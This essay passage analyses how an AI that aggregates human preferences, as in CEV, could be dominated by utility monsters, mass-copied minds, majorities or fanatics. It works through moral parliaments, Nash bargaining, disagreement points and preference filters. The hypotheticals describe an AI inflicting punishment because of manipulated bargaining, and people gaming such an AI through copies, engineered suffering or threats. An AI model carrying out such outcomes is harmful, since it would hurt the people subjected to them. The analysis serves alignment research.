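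If they allow it, the AI can no longer compare plans properly. Half of infinity and a millionth of infinity are both infinite, so a plan that gives him a one-in-two chance of salvation gets the same value as one that gives him a one-in-a-million chance. The AI could compare the chances of salvation first and consider everything else only when they are equal, but then the believer would decide nearly every question, because almost anything the AI does will change those chances slightly. A new road, for example, affects who meets a missionary. The other eight billion people would only break ties. If another believer thought the same outcome infinitely bad, the AI would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which has no answer.

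A utility function can also be unbounded without containing an infinity. Suppose Ana values every additional happy planet at one unit, however many there are, and nobody else ever has more than 100 units at stake. The other 8 billion people then have at most 800 billion units at stake in total, so Ana's preference outweighs all of theirs combined if her plan adds more than 800 billion happy planets. A very capable AI might find such a plan, since the part of the universe that humanity could affect contains about 10²² stars, according to *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought.

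Range normalisation would stop Ana, but it would make the weight of her preferences depend, strangely, on the size of the universe. In an essay in that series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider scaling moral views by the best and worst feasible futures. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this scale would have had to divide the weight of an unbounded view by more than a billion, without learning anything about ethics. In the same way, Ana's wish to save one inhabited planet would lose almost all its weight if astronomers made a similar discovery.

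### Ten billion copies

A large number of individuals can have the same effect even if no individual's claim is unusually large. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than ours, but we can easily imagine millions of times as many lives. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur this distinction by listing fast reproduction among the ways to become a super-beneficiary. The distinction matters here because capping each individual's claim does not limit the number of individuals.

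Suppose a rich man makes ten billion digital copies of his mind, and the AI gives each the same weight as a person. If every copy wants one outcome and every human wants the opposite just as strongly, the copies win by ten billion to eight billion. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) claim in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. If they are right, the AI's builders can't simply treat identical copies as one mind. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of minds.

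Shulman and Bostrom mention the option of making anyone who copies himself share his vote with the copies. This removes the political advantage of copying. But in an aggregate objective, a mind's weight also determines how much its suffering counts. If a million copies share one person's weight, torturing all of them counts no more than torturing one person. Copies can also become different people. Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, describes an AI scientist called Shriya who duplicates herself and leaves the duplicate at home with a baby. The duplicate soon becomes a different person, and it seems unfair to count her as only half a person.

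The builders could give each copy full weight for its own welfare and have the copies share one weight for their other wishes. The rich man could then design copies that would suffer terribly if his plan failed.

Schwitzgebel considers several other rules, using the example of a wealthy AI that makes a million duplicates just before an election. A seven-year waiting period, like the one many immigrants face before applying for citizenship, would only delay the problem, and eighteen years seems excessive for minds that are adults from the start. Limiting each mind to one copy a year would still let one mind become about a thousand in a decade and more than eight billion in 33 years. Designers could make copying as slow and demanding as human reproduction, though the minds might find this needlessly restrictive. The AI that combines the preferences could instead weight each mind by its running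 speed, because a mind that runs at a hundredth of human speed has a hundredth as much experience in a year. But people could then gain influence by buying faster hardware.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. We would probably require parents to post a bond large enough to support their children, or limit births with permits. Either rule restricts the freedom to reproduce, and bonds favour the rich. They would also allow limits on the political power of illegally made copies. Such limits remove the incentive to make the copies, but penalise them for what their maker did. The limits are also in tension with the paper's principle that how a being came into existence should not affect its moral status. Shulman and Bostrom reply that beings with equal status need not receive the same treatment in every respect.

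Relying on individual rights instead of a total would not avoid the difficulty, because rights require individuals we can count. One of Schwitzgebel's "fission-fusion monsters", which can divide and merge whenever they like, could become a million people to claim benefits and then become one person again. Even an equal basic income could fail, since Shulman and Bostrom point out that a fast-growing digital population could reduce each payment below what a human needs to live.

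### Limits on utility

The builders could try to prevent domination by changing how they combine utilities. Suppose a group of ten people faces two plans. Plan A gives each person 10 units of utility, while Plan B gives one person 200 and the other nine 1 each.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | **209** |
| Sum with each person's utility capped at 50 | **100** | 59 |
| Product | **10,000,000,000** | 200 |
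| Utility of the worst-off person | **10** | 1 |

A utility function is bounded if its values cannot go beyond a fixed limit. With a cap of 50, the AI ignores 150 of the 200 units in plan B and chooses plan A. It would choose plan B again with any cap above 91, and the builders cannot work out where the cap should be from any facts about the ten people.

Caps also work badly for suffering. If nobody's utility can fall below −100, someone at −99 has only one more unit to lose, however much worse her torture becomes. The AI would let her torture become far worse in order to spare two other people a loss of 0.6 units each. Chappell's tortured being might get no help, because easing its pain would add nothing to the total unless this brought it above −100. Caps on individuals also don't stop the rich man, who can always make more copies.

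Limiting the total instead does not protect the nine people in plan B. Suppose the AI converts each total T into T/(T + 100), which can never reach 1. Plan A then scores 0.50 and plan B about 0.68, so plan B still wins, as it would under any formula that always gives a higher total a higher score. The limit does make the AI less willing to gamble. It would now choose plan B over a gamble with equal chances of a total of 1,000 and a total of zero, even though the gamble has a higher expected total.

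The drawback is that once the total is near its limit, further lives add almost nothing. Suppose a world with n billion good lives scores n/(n + 10). The first ten billion lives add 0.5 to the score. If there are already 990 billion, another ten billion add about 0.0001, so the AI would value them about 1/5,000 as much as the first ten billion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a limit on the value of a whole future may have no practical effect if it applies to the value of the entire universe. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and a curve that levels off is almost straight over a short distance. An AI would therefore act as if value had no limit.

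If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, the AI needs a way to combine good and bad things. It could limit each separately and then add the results. Suppose one solar system of happy people is enough to reach half the maximum good, and one solar system of misery is equally bad. A civilisation spanning 10²² stars could then score no more than half the maximum if the people around one star were miserable. Or the AI could offset good and bad against each other before applying the limit. A million galaxies of misery balanced by enough galaxies of happiness would then score zero, no better than extinction. Adding a single happy solar system would raise the score to half the maximum, even though that future had barely changed.

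If people disagree about whether value has a limit, an AI that combines their preferences faces the problem of scale again. We can adapt MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of three moral views to Ana, Ben and Cara. Ana thinks there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, Ben thinks both are limited, and Cara thinks only the good is limited. The table sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for each of them.

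| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pleasant society in one solar system | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of the pleasant society, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A bold plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. On these scales, the cautious plan scores 1.6 and the bold plan scores −998. If we use range normalisation but keep extinction at 0, the bold plan wins by 0.50 to 0.41, because the normalisation divides Cara's numbers by about 10,000 and the others' numbers by 2.

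MacAskill and Moorhouse find both of these scales implausible. Under the methods they prefer, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger for the unbounded view, so Ana would have the most influence over choices between good futures. Having a bounded utility function therefore doesn't protect people from someone with an unbounded one. To protect them, the builders would have to impose a limit on Ana that she rejects.

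### Multiplying instead of adding

Under the product rule, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, the AI chooses the plan with the highest product of everyone's utilities. The rule is appealing because it needs no common unit. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten makes every plan's product ten times larger, so the plans stay in the same order. If the AI used this rule in the valley, replacing Ben's u with 10u + 3 could still change its decision, but only because of adding the 3.

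The product depends on where each person's zero is set. If we add 100 to everyone's utility under both plans for the ten people, plan B has the higher product, about 3.3 × 10²⁰ to 2.6 × 10²⁰, although nobody's preferences have changed. The builders therefore need a meaningful zero for each person.

The rule fails when anyone is at or below zero. Two people at −10 each have a product of 100, which is higher than the 25 they would have at 5 each. If one of the ten people is below zero, the product is negative, and the AI can raise it by making the other nine worse off. If someone is at exactly zero, the product is zero whatever happens to the others. The rule is therefore useless for Chappell's being, whose large claim is the easiest to defend.

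When everyone's utility is above zero, the product rule makes it harder for a utility monster to win, but not impossible. Plan B would beat plan A only if the favoured person got more than ten billion units. If the other nine got 5 each instead of 1, anything above 5,120 would be enough.

The rule gives one person much less protection against a crowd. Suppose a plan cuts Cara's utility from 10 to 0.01 and raises the utility of each of eight billion other people by a billionth of its present value. Cara's loss divides the product by 1,000, but the other people's gains multiply it by nearly 3,000, so the AI goes ahead. Copies can outweigh humans in the same way. If eight billion humans have 10 units each and ten billion copies have 1 each, the AI can raise the product by giving each copy 10 units and leaving each human with 1.

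Creating new minds also brings back the need for a common unit of utility. Adding a mind with a utility of 0.5 halves the product of everyone's utilities, but if we multiply that mind's utility scale by ten, adding it makes the product five times larger.

### Priority to the worst off

An AI could instead judge each plan by the person who does worst. A utility monster that is already doing well would get nothing more until everyone else had caught up, and making happy copies would give nobody any influence. But one person's small loss can block enormous gains. For example, the AI would reject a plan that gave nine people a million units of utility each if it lowered a tenth person, the worst off, from 1 to 0.99.

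A prioritarian rule is less extreme, because it still counts everyone else. If the AI adds the square roots of people's utilities, for example, plan A scores 31.6 and plan B 23.1. But plan B would win if the favoured person got more than about 512 units, so a large enough claim can override the rest under this rule too.

Both versions have difficulty with what Theron Pummer calls a Priority Monster, which Chappell mentions in a footnote. This is a being so much worse off than everyone else that giving it the slightest relief justifies great harm to them. The strict rule is especially vulnerable because the being need not gain much from what it takes. If the being's welfare is −1,000 and all the world's resources would raise it to −999.9, the AI would give it everything, unless this left someone else even worse off. Someone could control such an AI by creating a mind in agony that only their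 plan would relieve.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley doubts that a better formula would solve these problems. He cites the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorem that any complete ranking of possible populations must have at least one of six unattractive implications. One, which follows from adding up welfare, is that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Another, which follows from judging a population by its worst-off person, is that no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's fall from slightly above neutral to slightly below it. Eckersley argues that softer rules, such as a smooth minimum, don't escape the theorem and still require an exchange rate between competing aims.

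He thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the six implications into an AI that makes high-stakes decisions while people disagree so much about them. He would give it an objective that leaves some comparisons undecided. In those cases the AI could do nothing, ask a human or choose at random, and he admits that none of these is ideal. If it couldn't decide whether to make everyone else worse off to help Chappell's being, doing nothing would leave the being in agony.

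## Voting, bargaining and people who want others to suffer

The AI's builders could leave the decision to the people themselves instead of looking for a better formula. The AI would model what each person wants on reflection, and the modelled people would vote or negotiate. Voting needs no common unit, since a vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. In the valley, Ben and Cara prefer the farms to the dam, and Ana and Cara prefer the farms to the park, so the farms beat each alternative by two votes to one. A voting method satisfies the Condorcet criterion if it chooses the option that beats every other option head-to-head whenever such an option exists.

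The criterion gives a united majority complete control, even though it sounds fair. Suppose 51 people out of 100 most want the AI to persecute the other 49. Each member of the majority would gain only 0.1 from this, while each victim would lose 1,000. The plan beats every alternative by 51 votes to 49, so any method that satisfies the criterion must choose it, as Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. Even a simple sum of gains and losses would reject the plan, because the victims lose 49,000 in total and the majority gains 5.1. A majority can also do great harm without malice. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a majority that bans something it doesn't much value but a minority values highly.

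### A parliament that expects a lottery

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested a way to take this power away from majorities. His proposal was for someone unsure which moral theory is correct. She imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote, and she does what they decide. They believe a lottery will settle the vote, so an option with 30 per cent of the votes would have a 30 per cent chance of winning, but the option with the most votes always wins.

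*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the model with a woman called Kira choosing her dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about pigs, but not clams, and want linguine with clams. Ten care about clams too and want lentil curry, and the remaining 20 object only to pork. In an ordinary vote without bargaining, the pie would win if most of those 20 chose the curry. But delegates who expect a lottery to decide the outcome will make concessions to avoid a 40 per cent chance of pork. Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably win, because nobody strongly objects to it, although very few delegates rank it first.

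The same belief protects the 49 people from persecution. Suppose controlling all the resources is worth 10 to each member of a group, and a smaller share proportionately less. Under majority rule, the 51 take everything and persecute the rest, who have nothing to offer them. In the parliament, the minority's delegates think they have a 49 per cent chance of deciding everything, which they can trade away. Without a deal, each member of the majority expects 0.51 × 10.1, or about 5.2, and each member of the minority expects 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1,000, or about −505. If the majority takes 60 per cent of the resources and leaves the minority alone, each member of the majority gets 6 and each member of the minority gets 4. Both sides prefer this, so all 100 delegates can vote for it.

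Arbital adapts the parliament to CEV by giving the delegates to people instead of moral theories. An animal-rights activist, for example, would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Once a superintelligence could meet people's needs in other ways, few would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that cared intensely could secure the animals' safety by conceding little in return. Forethought similarly argues that a minority concerned about digital minds could protect them by bargaining with an indifferent majority.

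This protection depends on having something to trade. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion, imagines a parliament with only one decision to make and two options. Slightly more than half the delegates mildly prefer A, and the rest think A is vastly worse than B. The minority can't offer a compromise or a vote on another decision in return, so A wins. Other commenters suggest having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or adding dummy decisions that nobody will carry out.

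Newberry and Ord note that if the parliament votes separately on each decision, its choices can form a cycle, as majority votes between pairs of plans can. A single vote on everything avoids this and gives delegates the most room to trade, but it is far too complicated for a person to work out. A very capable AI might manage it, perhaps by having the delegates vote once on what kind of AI should succeed it. But a coalition could then vote for a successor that represents only its own members. One participant in the LessWrong discussion reported that two workshops in Boston had looked for a voting system that would reliably prevent this, without success.

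### The fanatics' bargain

Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes how such a parliament could agree to something monstrous. In its example, a handful of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the result doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding anyone.

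The fanatics' delegates most want the worst punishment the AI can devise. All the delegates expect a lottery in which even a few votes give an option some chance of winning, so the fanatics' delegates will vote for that punishment unless someone offers them a deal. The other delegates can't rule it out by outnumbering them, so they have to offer something in exchange for their votes. The fanatics prefer a large chance of a lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst one, and the heretics would rather accept the lesser punishment than risk the worst. Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

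The lottery they feared never takes place. The AI counts the votes instead, and the fanatics had far too few to win, so billions of people suffer a punishment to avoid a risk that never existed.

The "lesser" punishment can still be very bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. A reader pointed out that the problem could also arise without such large numbers, among five people deciding about cake and spanking, if one of them is a sadist.

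### How few people it takes

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital that reduces the objection to a short calculation. He assumes that if the parliament reached no agreement, one randomly chosen participant would decide everything. This random-dictator baseline follows from the delegates' belief in a lottery. He also assumes negative skew, meaning that the worst outcomes are much further below neutral than the best are above it. For example, an enemy might be able to do someone 100 units of harm with the same resources a friend would need to do her 1 unit of good.

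Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else. An ordinary person counts the best future as 1, nothing as 0 and hell as −100. At the baseline, she has a 99 per cent chance of the best future and a 1 per cent chance of hell, so her expected utility is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

If she gives up the entire future and the hostile people promise not to hurt her, she gets 0. That is better than −0.01, so her delegate would accept.

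More generally, let p be the share of people who are hostile, and let hell be k times as bad as the best future is good. An ordinary person's expected utility at the baseline is (1 − p) − pk, which is negative when k > (1 − p)/p. Even if her expected utility is positive, she will give up as much as p(1 + k) of the future to avoid the risk.

| Share of people who are hostile | Harm needed before others would give up everything (k) | Most that others would give up if k = 100 |
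|---|---|---|
| One in five | more than 4 | everything |
| 1 per cent | more than 99 | everything |
| 0.1 per cent | more than 999 | 10.1 per cent |
| One person in 8 billion | more than about 8 billion | about a millionth of 1 per cent |

The sadist among the five cake-eaters therefore has great leverage once a spanking is more than four times as bad as a cake is good. When k is well above the threshold, ordinary people would accept serious harm as well as the loss of the future, which is why Cederborg's heretics vote for their own torment. For example, if 1 per cent of people are hostile and hell is 1,000 times as bad as the best future is good, the baseline is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so an ordinary person would accept a punishment nine times as bad as the best future is good.

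These figures overstate the baseline, because they assume that any ordinary dictator would give everyone else the best possible future. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care most about worship but worship different deities. If Annie were dictator, Bob might get a future that he thought only half as good as the best. If all ordinary people were in this position, the baseline in Yudkowsky's example would fall from −0.01 to −0.505, and hostile people would need to threaten only half as much harm to take everything.

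Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV".

### What happens if nobody agrees

The calculation shows the most that ordinary people would concede, but the hostile people might settle for less. To predict the outcome we need a theory of bargaining, and the usual one is John Nash's. His solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, which is the outcome that bargainers assume will follow if they reach no agreement. Each person's utility at that point provides the meaningful zero that the product rule lacked when applied to raw utilities.

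Suppose Ana and Ben can share 10 units by cooperating. If both would otherwise get nothing, they take 5 each. If Ben would otherwise get 6 and Ana nothing, cooperating gains them only 4 units, and splitting those equally gives Ben 8 and Ana 2. What each person would get without an agreement is called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give two reasons why it matters so much. Nobody will accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than they would be without one, and anyone who would gain little from agreeing can drive a harder bargain.

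Suppose 99 ordinary people with the same aims must bargain with one man over all the world's resources. Each side's utility rises in proportion to its share, from 0 to 1, and hell is worth −100 to each of the 99. If they can't agree, one of the 100 is chosen at random to be dictator. If the man is merely selfish, he gets 1 per cent of the resources. If he would enjoy putting the others in hell twice as much as owning everything, he gets 3 per cent. At 50 times as much he gets 50.5 per cent, and at 90 times about 90 per cent. He won't accept less than a 1 per cent chance of putting the others in hell is worth to him, so his share grows with how much he would enjoy it.

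Yudkowsky's hostile 1 per cent would therefore get all the resources under Nash's rule only if they were extremely cruel or hell were even worse for everyone else. If hell is worth −10,000 to the others, a man who wants it only twice as much as he wants everything else gets all the resources, because the others are so desperate to agree.

The builders could avoid this by choosing another disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several for the case of moral theories, where there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The next table applies them to the man who wants hell 50 times as much as he wants everything else. It assumes that hell is again worth −100 to the others, and that the worst thing anyone could do to him is also worth −100 to him.

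| Disagreement point | Ordinary person's utility there | Hostile man's utility there | Resources he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 per cent |
| A random person decides everything | −0.01 | 0.5 | 50.5 per cent |
| Each person's worst outcome among those that nobody could improve without making someone else worse off | −100 | 0 | all |
| Each person's worst possible outcome | −100 | −100 | none |

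The third option gives him the most because its list of outcomes includes hell, which is terrible for the others, but nothing comparably bad for him. The list leaves out his torture because nobody wants to torture him, so the AI could improve that outcome for him without making anyone else worse off. It keeps hell because ending hell would disappoint him. If his torture is put back on the list, as in the last row, he gets nothing. No one's preferences change from row to row.

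Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was worse than at least one way of adding up the moral theories' values. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call this an open question.

### Sincere cruelty and extortion

People can also threaten harm they don't want. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources. She would gain nothing from the cruelty itself, so if Bob refuses, she has no reason to carry out the threat unless she has committed herself in advance. Yudkowsky's note and Cederborg's story are about people who would cause the suffering even if they had nobody to extort.

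An AI that knew what Alice wanted could make her threat ineffective. She would leave the animals alone if she became dictator, so the random-dictator baseline contains no cruelty for Bob to fear. The builders would also have to stop her delegate from committing itself to a cruel vote during the negotiations. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates, though he admitted that he had not fully specified what this meant. But a ban on blackmail would not stop the fanatics, because their delegates are voting for what they most want.

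In practice, the builders might find it hard to distinguish sincere cruelty from cruelty adopted to gain resources. If sincerely cruel people get a large share of the future's resources, someone who only wants the resources has a reason to become sincerely cruel before the AI examines his preferences. He could also raise his children to be cruel, or make digital copies of himself and edit them to be cruel.

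One advantage of majority rule is that a lone extortionist can't do much with his vote. In the LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky worried that a delegate could threaten to vote against something important until the others bought him off. One commenter replied that the others could ignore a lone holdout if they knew they had a safe majority. Under the pretended lottery, no majority seems safe, because every vote appears to change the odds.

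Threats can do great damage even without a lottery. If the same resources can produce 100 times as much harm as good, people who spend 1 per cent of the world's resources on carrying out threats cancel everything achieved with the other 99 per cent. This is the same calculation as Yudkowsky's, but with shares of resources instead of probabilities. Forethought adds that people with decent values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. It therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, but doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented them would win everyone's acceptance or last.

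### Taking away the leverage

Reflection under CEV would probably change many fanatics' minds, since some hatreds rest on mistakes, but the parliament would work only if reflection changed almost all of them. Suppose 80 million people, or 1 per cent of humanity, start out hostile, and reflection changes the minds of all but one in 10,000. The remaining 8,000 are a millionth of the population. They could still demand everything if the AI could make hell more than a million times as bad as the best future is good. Nobody knows whether that is possible, but it seems unwise to assume it isn't when a superintelligence would be designing hell.

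Telling the delegates how the AI really counts votes would also take power away from a small group of fanatics, but Cederborg notes that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. He would rather change which preferences the parliament considers, mainly by ignoring hostile preferences about a person unless that person approves.

A safer disagreement point seems more promising. If the AI does nothing until everyone agrees, neither the fanatics nor the 51 per cent can use it to hurt anyone without the victims' consent. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested something similar for moral theories, a fallback based on how a typical person lives, someone who is kind to her family, gives something to charity, cheats a little on her taxes and doesn't murder anyone. Another commenter objected that, in the model, failing to trade already leads to a lottery between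 the options each theory ranks highest, and saw no justification for using anything else.

For people, the obvious fallback is the world without the AI's help, but this favours those who are already doing well. Someone dying of a curable disease will accept almost any terms, while a healthy landowner can wait for better ones. Forethought notes that the result also depends on when people bargain, because the balance of power and the consequences of failing to agree can change.

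This fallback also leaves some leverage to people who want others to suffer. They get nothing for giving up harm they would like to cause, but they can still demand compensation for ending harm that already exists. If a man enjoys the thought of other people's illnesses, a cure would leave him worse off than having no agreement would, so the others would have to compensate him before the AI could cure anyone.

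## Restricting which preferences count

A man who enjoys other people's illnesses can demand concessions in return for a cure only if the AI counts his enjoyment. The builders could tell the AI to ignore such preferences before it combines the rest by adding or bargaining.

Suppose Gregg believes that heretics must burn and that Steve is a heretic. Steve wants to live in peace. Maya, who has never met either of them, wants everyone to have basic rights, but the courts that would protect those rights cost money. The AI can punish Steve, change nothing or set up the courts. The table gives everyone's utilities on a common scale, with the present situation at 0. It separates what people want for themselves from what they want for others.

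| | Punish Steve | Change nothing | Set up courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregg, for himself | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Gregg, about Steve | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Steve, for himself | −60 | 0 | 1 |
| Maya, for herself | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Maya, about everyone's rights | −20 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of everything | **20** | 0 | 7 |
| Sum without preferences about other people | −60 | **0** | −3 |
| Sum without Gregg's hostile preference | −80 | 0 | **7** |

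If the AI counts every preference, it burns Steve, because Gregg's conviction is stronger than Steve's fear and Maya's horror combined. Both ways of restricting which preferences count save Steve, but only one also gives Maya the courts she wants.

### Malice and popularity

Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilitarian total in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards Gregg can't require anyone to help him hurt Steve. Gregg remains a member of the moral community, so his preferences about his dinner and his health still count. Excluding only his hostile preferences is more precise than giving Gregg a negative weight. But the exclusion is a separate moral judgement that Harsanyi's theorem does not require, and an AI that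 applies the exclusion respects unanimity only among the preferences that remain.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting a much larger class of preferences, those about what other people get. He called these external preferences and distinguished them from personal preferences, which are about what someone gets for themselves. In his example, a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' wishes get extra weight, which he called double counting.

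On this view, even kind preferences can be unfair. Suppose Gregg and Steve both need the only available heart, and each would gain 1 unit of utility from it. If Gregg also has 20 friends who would each gain 0.1 from his survival, the total gain is 3 if he gets the heart and 1 if Steve does. Gregg gets it, and Steve dies because he is less popular, although nobody wishes him harm.

Dworkin doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of preference in practice. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own surroundings, but he may hold it only because of what he thinks of black people. Dworkin proposed giving people rights that no total of preferences can override.

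Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) compares rights, which block certain results, with filters, which remove objectionable preferences before the rest are added up. Filtering seems safer when the AI is very capable. If the builders only forbid burning, Gregg's wish to see Steve punished stays in the objective, and the AI has a reason to look for permitted ways to satisfy it. Suppose it could persuade everyone to shun Steve, which would raise Gregg's utility by 40 and lower Steve's by 20 and Maya's by 5. The total is 15, so the AI does this instead of setting up the courts.

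### Dropping everything about others, or only the hostile part

Armstrong considers applying both kinds of filter after the AI has constructed a utility function for each person. Dropping every preference about other people saves Steve but discards Maya's wish for everyone to have rights. Armstrong notes that it would also discard most preferences about social and cultural systems. The AI might even refuse to protect rights that everyone wants protected. Suppose the courts would leave Gregg, Steve and Maya each 2 worse off personally, but each valued the others' protection at 5. All three would favour the courts, but the filtered total would be −6, so the AI would not build them.

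This filter would also remove the only protection for beings whose preferences the AI does not count directly. Under CEV, for example, animals depend on the influence of people who care about them.

Dropping only hostile preferences keeps Maya's wish, and the courts win. Armstrong would still allow punishment that deters crime or gives a victim retribution, but not punishment for the sake of abstract justice. Many people want such punishment without being cruel. Suppose a man secretly murders a hermit, who forgives him before dying, and an accident then leaves the murderer unable to hurt anyone again. Punishing him in secret would neither deter nor console anyone, but Maya may still think he deserves prison. Armstrong's filter discards her preference along with Gregg's, since both want someone to suffer because he deserves it. The builders would have to decide what each person deserves in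 order to keep her preference and drop his.

Armstrong also asks how to distinguish wanting high status from wanting others to have low status. Some arithmetic shows why this is hard. Let G be Gregg's wealth and S be Steve's, and suppose Gregg gains 1 unit of utility for each pound he owns and 2 for each pound by which he is richer than Steve. His utility is

G + 2(G − S) = 3G − 2S

Both expressions describe the same preference. If the builders take the hostile part to be Gregg's wish to be ahead of Steve, they remove 2(G − S) and leave G. If they take it to be his wish for Steve to be poor, they remove −2S and leave 3G, so Gregg's desire for money counts three times as much as under the first reading. The builders could not tell which reading is right from any choice Gregg makes.

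Armstrong suggests that people in a moral parliament might agree by themselves to drop hostile preferences as a compromise, since they often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's. If each person values controlling a neighbour at 3 and keeping control of their own life at 8, everyone gains 5 from a rule against controlling others. But Gregg would give up 100 and get nothing back, because Steve has no wish to control him. A majority that felt safe would also have little reason to agree, and fanatics would use the leverage that a random-dictator baseline gives them. The builders would probably have to impose the filter before the bargaining started, so they could not justify it as something everyone had agreed to.

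### Letting the person concerned decide

Cederborg proposes in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the AI ignore a preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his well-being or he approves of the AI considering it. The same rule protects everyone else. Gregg's wish fails both tests, while Maya's counts as concern, so the courts win again. If the AI used a parliament, Gregg's delegate could no longer threaten Steve with the worst punishment, and Steve's delegate would have no reason to accept a lesser one.

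The builders would not have to decide whether Gregg is malicious. Someone might want every heretic to live in a monastery because he likes the idea of such a world, not because he wants them to suffer. A filter for hostility might miss this preference, but Steve could refuse it. Steve could also approve a preference that looks hostile, such as a boxing opponent's wish to knock him out.

Concern for well-being is a weaker safeguard because it doesn't require Steve's approval. An inquisitor might want to burn him to save his soul. Idealisation would remove that preference if burning people doesn't save their souls, but milder paternalistic preferences might remain after any amount of reflection. The builders could require approval in every case, but then the AI would ignore people's concern for infants, who can't approve of anything.

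Deciding which preferences are about Steve is harder. Gregg might want a law that anyone who denies his god must burn, which mentions nobody by name. Or he might want the AI to be ethical, and believe that an ethical AI would punish heretics. If we read "about" narrowly, this second preference is about the AI, and Steve has no say in it. We could instead count any preference as being about Steve if satisfying it would change his life, but then Ana's wish for a dam is about everyone in the valley, and Ben can have the AI ignore it.

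In a reply to *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Dalrymple, 2023), Cederborg admits that his rule is underspecified and that many borderline cases would be treated arbitrarily. He thinks the clear cases are still informative, because an AI that plainly gives Steve no such influence is dangerous to Steve. This is a good reason to reject some designs, but it doesn't tell the builders how to write the rule.

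Cederborg says that an AI with this rule no longer does what a group wants, and he sees this as necessary. If an AI did what humanity wanted, billions of other people would decide which preferences about Steve it adopted, and Steve would have no reason to expect help from it. Cederborg argues that an AI that serves a group can be terrible for the group's members, just as a person can want things that would kill every cell in their body.

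He may be exaggerating the difference, since a country whose constitution protects minorities can still do much of what its people want. But protecting each person's private choices can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970. Suppose there is one copy of a scandalous book. Gregg wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Steve enjoy it. Steve would most like Gregg to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If the AI ignores each man's preferences about what the other reads, Steve gets the book, although both would prefer Gregg to have it. Cederborg's rule would allow the better result if each approved of the other's preference, but it doesn't specify whether Steve can make his approval depend on Gregg's.

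Cederborg acknowledges that the rule can't guarantee people get what they want. He argues that it at least avoids contradictions, because it gives people influence over which preferences the AI adopts rather than overlapping control over what happens.

### Allowing only Pareto improvements

Another safeguard counts every preference but limits the AI to Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off by their own preferences. David Dalrymple argues in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* that decisive uses of powerful AI should come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. He would choose among plans by Nash bargaining, with a random dictator as the disagreement point.

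Cederborg objected that this would give a few fanatics enormous leverage. Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, replied that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Burning Steve would leave him worse off than in that world, so Gregg couldn't order it even as dictator.

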